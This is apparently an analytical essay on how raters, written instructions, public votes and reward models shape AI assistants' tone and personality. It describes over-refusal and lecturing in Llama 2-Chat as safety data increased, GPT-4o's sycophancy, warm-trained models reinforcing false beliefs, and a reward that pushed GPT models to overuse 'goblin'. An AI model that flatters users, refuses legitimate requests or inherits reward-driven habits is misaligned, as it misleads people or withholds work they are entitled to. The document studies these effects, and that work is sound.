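| Negative | 36% | -0.043 |
| Very negative | 54% | -0.003 |

Voters preferred cheerful answers, but length and formatting explained part of that preference. When LMArena's analysis accounted for length and formatting, the gap in weight between very positive and neutral answers fell from 0.088 to 0.054. Length had a weight of 0.238. Emojis had a weight of about zero, so Maverick's emojis probably won it few votes by themselves. This fits the 2024 Arena votes, in which friendliness hardly mattered.

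Arena suggested that very negative answers did well because some users ask a chatbot to roast them. Its examples suggest that some may also have done well because they were correct. One answer labeled very negative told a user that nobody had ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question was nonsense. OpenAI's 2022 instructions would have praised at least the first half of that reply. The example labeled negative got a riddle wrong, concluding that a girl whose three brothers each have two sisters has seven sisters, when she has one. Negative answers may therefore lose because they are worse, and Arena's operators acknowledged that their analysis couldn't rule out a link between tone and quality.

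Controlling for both tone and style lowered the experimental Maverick and xAI's assistant Grok-3 in the rankings and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7. It is still odd that Maverick was so enthusiastic, because voters seem to have rewarded mostly length. Perhaps optimization exaggerated a mild taste for cheerfulness, as it can in theory, or perhaps Meta used raters who liked cheerfulness more than Arena voters did.

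Style control later became the usual view. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded an exception in August 2025 for the search leaderboard, where style had different effects. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, listed style control as the default for text in late 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* currently requires a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can evaluate the model again. Companies may still test anonymous variants privately, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models.

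These corrections change the ranking but not what voters like, so a model trained on the raw votes still picks up their preference for longer answers. A company that cares most about the corrected ranking has less reason to pad its answers, so the choice of regression may influence the personality of future models even if no one gives voters instructions.

### Whether instructions restrain approval or replace it

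The best argument for using votes is that they come from the people the assistant serves. InstructGPT's paid raters had to guess what a customer wanted, while users know why they asked and whether the answer helped.

Evidence from 2025 supports parts of this argument. In the Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues analyzed, factual correctness had a strength of 0.11, third after structure and length, and an avoidant tone had a strength of -0.07. Public voters therefore tended to vote against evasive answers, which Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data had rewarded. They also favored length less than MultiPref's paid raters did, though the two groups judged different material. User feedback helped reveal GPT-4o's flattery within three days, after OpenAI's own process had let it through.

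The usual explanation is that approval in the moment can differ from later judgment. OpenAI gave this explanation when it wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". It fits the contrast between the successful A/B test and the update's withdrawal a few days after launch. But the A/B test involved a small number of users and the complaints came after a launch to everyone, so different people may have had different opinions. OpenAI did not publish ratings from the same users at two times. Asking people to rate an answer again a week later, after they had acted on it or reconsidered it, would show how often approval fades and for which kinds of answer.

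The Arena's operators have found other ways in which votes can mislead. In September 2025 they began removing votes they considered arbitrary, from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In 2026 they started turning some ordinary conversations into contests between two models, and found that voters favored the answer on the left. Voters also favored models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns, perhaps because they were used to its style or because such a model continued the conversation more smoothly. Arena now corrects for both effects.

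Whether written instructions can work better than user approval depends on the trait. With a rule against flattery, raters can check, for example, whether a business plan that an answer praises is likely to work. Users who want to hear good news have little reason to check, so an instruction can improve on their approval. Raters have no comparable test for a rule that answers should be short or calm. Such a rule replaces the public's taste with the developer's, which may suit fewer people.

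Even a good rule has to affect training to work. OpenAI's April update was sycophantic even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic's 2022 workers slightly favored answers that agreed with the user even though they had been told to reward honesty. OpenAI's account suggests that its primary reward signal had restrained flattery until other signals weakened its influence. The company did not explain whether that signal came from instructed raters, a model applying the Model Spec, or a mixture, so the episode is better evidence for the value of a restraining signal than for any particular instructions to people.

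In June 2026 the Arena's operators launched a leaderboard for agents, assistants that carry out tasks with tools. It ranks them on user behavior, such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again. These signals are closer to a considered judgment than a vote is, because people tend to keep work they can use. Similar signals are harder to find for conversation, where a user may need weeks to learn whether encouragement to leave a job was good advice.

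## OpenAI's personality instructions in 2026: Project Lily and the Nerdy reward

The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025 broke the rules in the company's Model Spec, a public document about how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In 2024 OpenAI offered the first version of the Spec to data labelers as well as researchers. Evidence from 2026 suggests that at least some raters work from separate guides that OpenAI has not published, so the Spec may not contain all the labeling instructions behind ChatGPT.

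### What the Model Spec covers

By October 2025, OpenAI had written most of the Model Spec as direct instructions to the model, with an overview mainly for human readers. OpenAI's March post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers should be able to use the Spec to understand and debate the models' behavior. That list doesn't include raters, and those who work through vendors aren't employees. The post also calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and notes that it leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The Spec could still reach raters indirectly, because the staff who write their guides may draw on it.

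OpenAI gives the Spec's rules different levels of authority. Tone and style are defaults that the model may change on a hint, so a user who writes in slang can get a casual reply without asking for one. The rules on truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. A user who seems to want praise for a weak poem has only hinted, so those rules still apply. The March post also explains how to settle a conflict between the sections "Be warm" and "Do not lie". The assistant should be polite without telling white lies that flatter users against their own interest.

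OpenAI changed the Spec twice more that year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the August version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false premises, which had led InstructGPT to speculate about eating socks. In October OpenAI rebuilt the document on five values. The models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

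The October values address hedging more directly than tone. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care means attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, all of which an assistant with a cool tone could do. When the assistant describes itself, the honesty wording covers what it knows and does, which a developer can often check, but not whether it has feelings.

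Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance. The company argued that style should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, as shown by their comments and context. It kept the firmer rule on objectivity, so the model shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks the user wants it to. In one example, the model helps someone compare job offers and uses their earlier comment that they prefer predictable hours. The model should say that it is assuming this preference still matters, which is a useful kind of hedging because the person can correct it.

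OpenAI also began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", since people now use its models in many settings. In 2022, raters had settled borderline cases by imagining a customer assistant.

The October Spec is less useful to raters on tone than the earlier versions were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it philosophically and practically similar to the old one, but complained that many new examples have answers too obvious to teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. Raters need help with those cases. If two answers are both accurate and polite but one is a little chattier, the advice to follow the user's preferences doesn't settle which is better unless the rater knows something about the user.

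The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which can differ from how they do behave. OpenAI usually tries to write it up to three months ahead of its current models, and said in October that they did not yet fully reflect the new version. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models from several developers against the developers' own specifications, using one model to write test prompts for each statement and recording how another responded. It reported significant gaps between the specifications and the models' behavior. OpenAI's March post gives several reasons for such gaps, including training that inadvertently teaches the wrong behavior. It also says that shaping a model's personality and shaping how it expresses uncertainty often require different training techniques, so even a perfect Spec would not fix both at once.

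### Rating real conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes how some of OpenAI's raters work. OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several answers. One leaked guide describes an excellent answer as helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

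International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* adds that contractors use a scale from one to seven, as InstructGPT's raters did, and should steer ChatGPT toward restrained, professional language with fewer emojis, less flattery and less "AI-speak" (stock phrasing associated with chatbots). Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* also lists patronizing tones as a fault and gives examples of the rule on self-description. ChatGPT may say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like."

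This rule is narrower than the one DeepMind wrote for Sparrow, which also barred claims of opinions and preferences. A model that has just searched the web can truthfully say "I found some information", but no model can truthfully say it has worked as a chef. The ban on "I know what that's like" matters most when a user is upset. If a user writes that their father has died, one answer might begin "I know what that's like, and I'm so sorry" and another "I'm so sorry. Losing a parent is very hard." The second is about as warm and doesn't claim that the model has lost someone, so it should score higher. Raters who apply the rule this way can teach ChatGPT to be sympathetic without making up personal experiences, which OpenAI had already named as its aim in 2025.

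The reported rules give much less guidance on hedging. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported in *Deine ChatGPT-Chats werden mitgelesen* that answers should sound clever but modest. That account is third-hand, since Heute cited the German magazine t3n, which cited 404 Media. "Modest" could also just as easily mean not boasting as expressing doubt.

The contractor's summary of the user's intent may strongly affect what counts as "appropriately warm". If a user asks whether it's normal to feel nothing after a funeral, a contractor who reads this as a request for information will favor a short explanation of grief, while one who reads it as a plea for reassurance will favor something gentler. Both can follow the guide faithfully and reward different personalities. The contractors have more context than InstructGPT's raters, who couldn't see where a prompt came from. Some tasks include a "user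 memories summary" of how the person has used ChatGPT before, which may include where they live.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes an experiment in which researchers trained several models, including Meta's Llama, to respond more warmly and empathetically. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief, so if an original did this in 10 of 100 conversations, its warm version would do it in about 14. The warm models also gave more wrong answers and more problematic medical advice, particularly when users expressed emotion or vulnerability.

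That result matters for Project Lily because, according to Tom's Hardware, its contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts. A warm answer with a subtle error could therefore beat a plain, correct one. The instruction against flattery offers some protection, but only when the contractor can tell that the answer agrees with something false. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks accuracy. If so, what the assistant learns depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each team's scores, as Sparrow's behavior depended on the weight DeepMind gave its rules.

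One contractor said that the work was repetitive and that the guidelines often changed and sometimes contradicted one another. The published accounts don't identify the contradictory rules, though a rater could easily have trouble reconciling "appropriately warm" with restraint. Changes can cause problems even if each version is clear. Suppose contractors choose the warmer of two answers 65% of the time under one version of a guide and 45% of the time under the next. (A developer can derive such choices from scores on a seven-point scale by comparing the scores.) If OpenAI pooled equal numbers of judgments from both periods, the reward model would learn a 55% preference for warmth. At a beta of 0.02, RLHF could make almost every answer warm, although contractors following the current guide slightly prefer cooler answers. A developer can avoid this by recording which version applied to each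 judgment, as Mercor advises its clients to do.

### What OpenAI confirmed

Cox relied on leaked guides, Slack channels, the rating system, real prompts, and a person who works on the prompts. OpenAI's reported replies dealt mainly with privacy. The company told 404 Media that it uses software to remove personal information from conversations before contractors see them, and acknowledged that the software makes mistakes. It did not directly say whether it had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, it pointed to a page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance".

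| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People review ChatGPT conversations to improve the models | Leaked material, and OpenAI's own page |
| OpenAI filters out personal details first, imperfectly | OpenAI's statement |
| The guide asks for warmth and bars claims of personal experience | Leaked material |
| The rules change and conflict | One contractor |
| The work pays more than $50 an hour | One contractor |

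The guide is hard to connect to any assistant's behavior for two reasons. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the material doesn't identify the model the contractors are helping to train. OpenAI also hasn't explained how it uses the scores. It could train a reward model on them, or use them mainly to compare finished models, as it did with the grades InstructGPT's raters gave under the printed instructions.

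The leaks also contain little about who the raters are. Crossing Hurdles recruits some of them, and Mercor handles payment. The contractor who reported earning more than $50 an hour lives in North America, according to The Insider. That rate is over three times the median wage in the 2025 union survey of US data workers, but one worker's pay can't show what the hundreds of others earn. None of the accounts gives the raters' nationalities or ages.

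Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it. OpenAI's equivalent setting is on by default for individual accounts.

### Contractors who use AI, and one who picks the worst answer

A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's vendors had removed contractors for using AI to do their work. Some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches.

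Some of OpenAI's contractors review other contractors' work. An internal document forbids these reviewers from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation software. Instead, they look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They may not tell contractors why they suspect them, so that cheaters don't learn what to hide. This also keeps honest contractors who write that way from learning what to change. The ban on translation software favors reviewers who are comfortable in English, and these reviewers help decide whose judgment stays in the data.

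When contractors secretly use a model to rate answers, the developer gets AI feedback without having chosen the model or its instructions. This may not matter much for some traits. On the same MultiPref pairs, GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers only slightly more often than the human raters did. It could matter more for stock phrasing, because a model may not penalize phrases it often uses itself. Contractors also write critiques. If a model wrote those too, and OpenAI trained on them, the training could bring back the phrasing that Project Lily is trying to remove.

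A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer and sometimes picked at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, "since there are hundreds of other people also rating prompt results", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

Arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If 1% of judgments come from people who deliberately reverse the usual choice, the better answer wins 64.7% of the time and the gap is about 0.61. If 10% do, it wins 62% of the time and the gap falls to 0.49. The better answer still gets the higher reward until deliberately reversed judgments make up half the total. If 10% of judgments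 are random instead, the gap falls only to about 0.55.

Sabotage and boredom mostly weaken the signal from the other raters, and the developer can partly compensate by training harder on the reward. But if many contractors rely on the same model, its biases shift all their judgments in the same direction, and hiring more contractors who use it won't average out the shift.

### Why GPT models talked about goblins

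In April 2026 OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, an unusually detailed account of how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a larger one.

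OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The system prompt for that option described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part of the prompt that OpenAI published did not mention goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)).

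That concentration alone doesn't show that training caused the habit, because the prompt could have drawn out an association in the pretraining text between nerdy people and fantasy games. OpenAI examined the training itself by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

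The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not answers, so it doesn't show how much higher the creature outputs scored. OpenAI didn't publish the number of datasets, but the percentage requires at least 21. If there were 21 and the reward were equally likely to lean either way in each, it would favor the creature outputs in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. The result would be less surprising if the datasets had similar prompts.

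Even a small preference could have made goblins common. Suppose one playful answer in 1,000 contains a goblin before training, and the Nerdy reward scores such answers 0.1 points higher. At a beta of 0.02, training to the optimum would put goblins in about 13% of playful answers. OpenAI has not published the actual score difference or the training settings.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

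OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also increased in answers without it. The company tracked mentions during training in both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, if mentions grew from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers, they might have grown from 0.01% to 0.05% of other answers. Both are fivefold increases, though few ordinary users would see a goblin mentioned at the lower rates.

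OpenAI then described a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often.
4. OpenAI reuses the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The next model starts out more inclined to use the word.

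The reuse matters because the increases compound. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning triples the odds of a creature word that starts in 0.1% of answers. After three rounds, the share would be about 2.6% if each model started where the last ended, compared with about 0.3% if every model started from the same 0.1%. The penalty on drift does little to stop this, because the starting model already uses the word more often.

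OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the model overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy option, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that option. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to limit mentions of goblins, then published a command that let users remove the instruction.

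This is much stronger evidence about cause than OpenAI's earlier guesses about InstructGPT's hedging or ChatGPT's favorite phrases. The company identified a particular reward, measured its bias, and watched the behavior change during training. It did not report training two otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward, so some other reward could have contributed to the rise in both conditions. It also removed the reward and filtered the data in the same fix, which makes it hard to tell how much each step helped. The post explains the goblins but not the overfamiliar manner that users had originally complained about.

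OpenAI doesn't identify what produced the Nerdy reward. Raters could have compared answers for playfulness, and a reward model could have learned that creatures were a good sign of it. A model could have graded the answers against a written description of the personality. OpenAI could also have combined the two by training a model to copy a small number of human judgments. If raters were responsible, their original choices should already favor answers with creatures. If those choices were neutral and the reward still favored creatures, the preference came from the reward model. If a model graded the answers, OpenAI could remove the word "playful" from its instructions, grade the same answers again, and see whether those with goblins still scored higher.

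### When a model ranks its own answers

The source of the judgments is clear in Anthropic's character training, which the company introduced with its Claude 3 models in 2024. Researchers list traits they want Claude to have, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. Claude writes messages that users might send on subjects related to a trait, produces several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a preference model on these rankings and uses it to train Claude. Constitutional AI had applied the same idea mainly to harmlessness, while character training shapes the assistant's manner. No human rates answers at this stage, though researchers check how each trait changes the model's behavior.

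The people who write the traits shape the resulting personality, but so does Claude, because it judges which answers best fit each trait. Suppose the trait is curiosity, and in Claude's pretraining text curious people ask a lot of questions. Claude may then rank an answer that ends with a question above one that doesn't, even when the user only wanted a train time. After training, the assistant could end most of its replies with a question, although no researcher asked for that. OpenAI's experience with "playful" shows that encouraging a general manner can produce a specific habit the developer never intended.

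Human raters bring their own associations to a word such as "curious" too, but in a varied group many of these cancel out, whereas a single model may read the word the same way every time. Human raters can also ask what a rule means, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did on Slack in 2022, and a researcher may learn from the question that the rule is unclear. A model that ranks thousands of answers will usually apply its own reading. In Coyne's terms, it is a very reliable extension of the designers on the points they wrote down and a source of hidden preferences on everything else.

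A model's reading of a trait is easier to study, though. Researchers can cheaply have it rank the same answers again with one sentence of the trait changed, without worrying that it remembers its previous choices. They can also give the original traits to a different model. If the winning answers change mostly with the wording, the people who wrote the traits are mostly responsible for the result. If they change mostly with the model, the personality depends heavily on that model's earlier training, which may include comparisons by human raters. In that case "no human rates" is true only of the last step, and the judgments of people Anthropic paid years earlier could still affect which answer Claude considers curious.

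## Separating the raters' effect from pretraining and prompts

OpenAI could trace its models' goblin references to one reward because it had the training records. Outsiders usually have only the finished assistant and some published labeling instructions. If those instructions call for politeness and the assistant is polite, the instructions may be the cause. But the starting model may already have been polite, or the company may have asked for politeness in the system prompt.

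The raters' effect can't be determined from the finished assistant alone, because at RLHF's optimum the assistant's odds of showing a trait depend on both the starting model's odds and the raters' preference. Suppose an assistant trained with a beta of 0.2 opens half its answers warmly. The starting model may have done so in 10% of its answers, with raters who chose the warmer answer 61% of the time. It may already have done so in half, with raters who had no preference. Or it may have done so in 80%, with raters who made the assistant cooler by choosing the warmer answer only 43% of the time.

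To isolate the raters' effect, a researcher needs two models that differ only in who the raters were or only in the instructions the raters received. The pretrained model, demonstrations, prompts, candidate answers, training settings and system prompt all have to match. The researcher should also train several models under each condition, because models trained the same way still differ a little by chance.

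System prompts can matter a good deal. In *Llama 2* (2023), raters compared Llama 2-Chat, Meta's assistant at the time, with ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons when ChatGPT had a system prompt and 44% when it had none, though neither model had been retrained. The raters were judging overall helpfulness, so the difference may not come entirely from ChatGPT's manner.

### Meta's safety data, from none to all

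Meta also published part of its instructions to raters. Under them, a safe answer should first address any immediate danger, then explain the risks to the user, then give more information if possible. For one of Meta's test prompts, "Tell me how to get a 20" waist", a good answer would therefore discuss the user's health before offering any advice. When raters wrote example answers to risky prompts, they had to put harmlessness ahead of being informative or helpful.

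Meta chose raters who already shared its standards, which in Coyne's terms made them extensions of the company. Candidates took four tests. In one they had to agree with Meta on 80% of the answers, and in another they had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Managers then reviewed the raters' work and could edit its style.

The researchers then trained six models, each on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness samples plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. The paper includes the six models' answers to a request for comedy roast jokes.

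| Share of safety data | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | Gives the insults without comment |
| 1% | Gives insults and asks the user not to hurt anyone's feelings |
| 10% | Gives an insult and a longer reminder that these are just jokes |
| 25% | "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI", followed by milder jokes |
| 50% | The same opening, with advice about wit and wordplay but no jokes |
| 100% | Nearly the same as at 50% |

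All three traits changed. The caveats came first, and by 25% the assistant was scolding the user and describing itself as "just an AI." Meta's rule about the order of a safe answer accounts for the warnings but not for "just an AI," which describes the assistant rather than a risk. This is only one prompt, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

Meta also counted false refusals, in which the model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. It wrote 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for Christmas crack (a kind of candy). As the share of safety data grew, refusals of these prompts rose from 15% to 27%. Refusals of ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. The average helpfulness score stayed level, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the change.

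A 12-point gap on 210 prompts is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. But the refusal rate was already 15% at the low end, and the extra safety data can't explain those refusals. They may come from pretraining, from the helpfulness data, or from mistakes by the classifier that Meta used to detect refusals.

The experiment is good evidence that the safety data caused the additional refusals, because the helpfulness data stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the instructions, because each increase in safety data added risky prompts, answers and raters' judgments together. A model that saw the word "bomb" mostly in prompts that called for a refusal could learn to refuse a request for a "bomb drink", whatever the instructions said about tone. Meta placed the experiment in the RLHF stage but described a recipe for supervised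 fine-tuning. It had collected only a few thousand written safety demonstrations before it switched to comparisons, so raters probably did not write most of the 100,000 samples by hand.

Some of Llama 2-Chat's lecturing may not have come from raters. Meta used context distillation, as Anthropic had, but with short written instructions instead of sample dialogues. One instruction was that, when in doubt, it was better to "point out what is problematic" with a question than to say "I don't know". In one of Meta's examples, a user asks whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because Republicans are fat and lazy. Before this training, the model's answer explained that the symbol came from a 19th-century cartoonist. Afterward, its answer criticized the stereotype and never explained the elephant. Meta later kept such answers only when its safety reward model, which was trained on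 raters' judgments, scored them above the originals, so raters did have an indirect influence.

Meta responded to over-refusal in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports false refusals alongside safety violations, and describes a "refusal tone guideline" that all new safety data had to follow. Meta also found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. The same ratings can therefore have different effects on different models.

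### The words that tuning changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a tuned model's answer the untuned model would have written anyway. They had Llama 2-Chat write an answer, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the untuned base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token Llama 2-Chat had chosen.

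Over 1,000 examples, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly matters of style, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "sorry" and "Remember", which often introduced a closing reminder. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model would have written the same breed name and the same facts about weight and length. By this measure, an assistant's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and tuning changes its tone, caveats and refusals.

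The percentages make tuning look less important than it is, because the base model was always given the tuned model's answer up to that point. If that answer began "I cannot", the base model would naturally continue the refusal, and nearly every later word could count as unchanged. Rankings also hide changes in probability. Suppose the base model gives a word a 40% chance and the tuned model gives it 95%, and both rank it first. For ten such words in a row, the base model would write the whole phrase about once in 10,000 attempts, and the tuned model about 60% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tracked probabilities and found that the two models differed most at the start of an answer, where greetings and refusals usually appear.

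The comparison covers all of Meta's tuning, so it can't separate the effect of the raters' demonstrations from that of their preference judgments. In two other pairs of models, the tuned version had learned from example answers without RLHF, and much the same words had shifted. A model can therefore sound like an assistant without being trained on preference judgments.

Lin and colleagues next tried to produce the same manner without tuning. They gave a base model a system prompt and three sample answers, 671 words in total, before each question. Each sample affirmed the user's question, listed points in detail, and closed with a friendly summary. GPT-4 scored the model's answers from 1 to 5 on engagement and four other qualities, and ChatGPT scored their safety.

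| Model and setup | Engagement | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no samples | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, plainly written samples | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, system prompt and three styled samples | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (tuned) | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B, no samples | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, system prompt and three styled samples | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
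| Llama 2-Chat 70B (tuned) | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The larger base model did slightly better than its tuned version, and the smaller one came close to its tuned version except on safety. Plainly written examples barely helped, so the style of the examples mattered, though the styled version also had the system prompt. Anthropic had used example dialogues in the same way before its workers rated anything. The tuned 70B model also refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, the same kind of extra refusal that Meta's own experiment produced.

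Raters still matter despite these results. Lin and colleagues modeled the samples on ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose frequent use of lists they attributed to reward models trained on human feedback. A few hundred words can make a base model copy this style, but OpenAI's raters probably helped to form it. One of OpenAI's own models also graded the base model's answers. Human judges agreed with the models' pairwise verdicts 87.8% of the time, so the grades didn't merely reflect an OpenAI model's preference for its own style.

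### Leanings that a reward model starts with

A reward model reflects more than its raters' preferences. Developers usually make one by training a copy of a language model further on preference comparisons, so it starts with whatever that model learned from its text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

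Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love". In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

The researchers then ran a controlled version, training pairs of reward models, one from a small Llama and one from a small Gemma, with identical settings and data within each pair. Between pairs they varied the number of comparisons, from 13,000 to 106,000, and the source dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training. In the run the researchers followed most closely, with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing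 about a third of the way through. It became small only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after 100,000.

Anthropic's 2022 collection had about 162,000 comparisons, which might be enough to overcome one inherited leaning but not several. This estimate is rough because the researchers' models were tiny by commercial standards. The researchers started from versions that the developers had already tuned, but found the same difference in the pretrained versions.

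It's hard to judge tone from one-word answers. Christian and colleagues wrote that RLHF and related techniques "effectively address style, tone, and avoidance of harmful content", though they didn't test this. An inherited leaning is more likely to affect what an answer recommends than how friendly it sounds. If a user is deciding whether to take a promotion far from home, one reward model might give a higher score to an answer that stresses family and the other to an answer that stresses independence, even if both answers were equally warm.

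*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of different social groups. How closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model and much less on the social group, though the models tended to favor the same groups. The effect of the model combines the effects of its pretraining and its training data, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

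*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on contested questions through each stage of training after pretraining. Training on example answers largely set the stances. Preference training on widely used datasets changed them little or not at all, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. It did change them when the answers differed more. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a rater's taste can't influence the model when the candidate answers are alike. If hedging and tone work the same way, the people who write example answers have more influence than the people who compare answers. But Zhou and colleagues' three OpenAI models suggest otherwise for hedging, since confident phrases overtook doubtful ones only after RLHF.

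### Changing only the raters, or only the instructions

Some recent experiments come close to changing only the raters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana and Wu (2026) used a public dataset that records each rater's demographics. They trained some Llama models on all the judgments and others only on those of a panel drawn by lottery to match the population, as in a citizens' assembly. They trained a third group on all the judgments but gave more weight to those from underrepresented raters. They then scored the models against 75 principles from a separate representative panel of Americans. The models trained on the lottery panel's judgments ranked first under all six methods of combining the scores, the reweighted models beat the unweighted ones, and the differences grew with model size.

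So the make-up of the rater pool can change a finished model, at least in how well it follows principles from a representative panel. The experiment doesn't measure warmth or hedging. Choosing different raters may also have changed the prompts, because in some datasets, such as PRISM, only one person judged each exchange.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used a similar design, training separate models on balanced sets of ratings from different demographic groups. It measured toxicity and emotional awareness. Emotional awareness is close to tone, but neither measure covers how an assistant describes itself.

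*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) controlled the answers more tightly. For each of 13 groups, it paired a reply that took the group's most common position in a survey with one that took another position, and marked the first as preferred. Nobody judged the replies, so a group's taste in wording could not affect which one was preferred. The researchers also discarded every reply that hedged or refused, which suits a study of opinions but removes the behavior that matters here.

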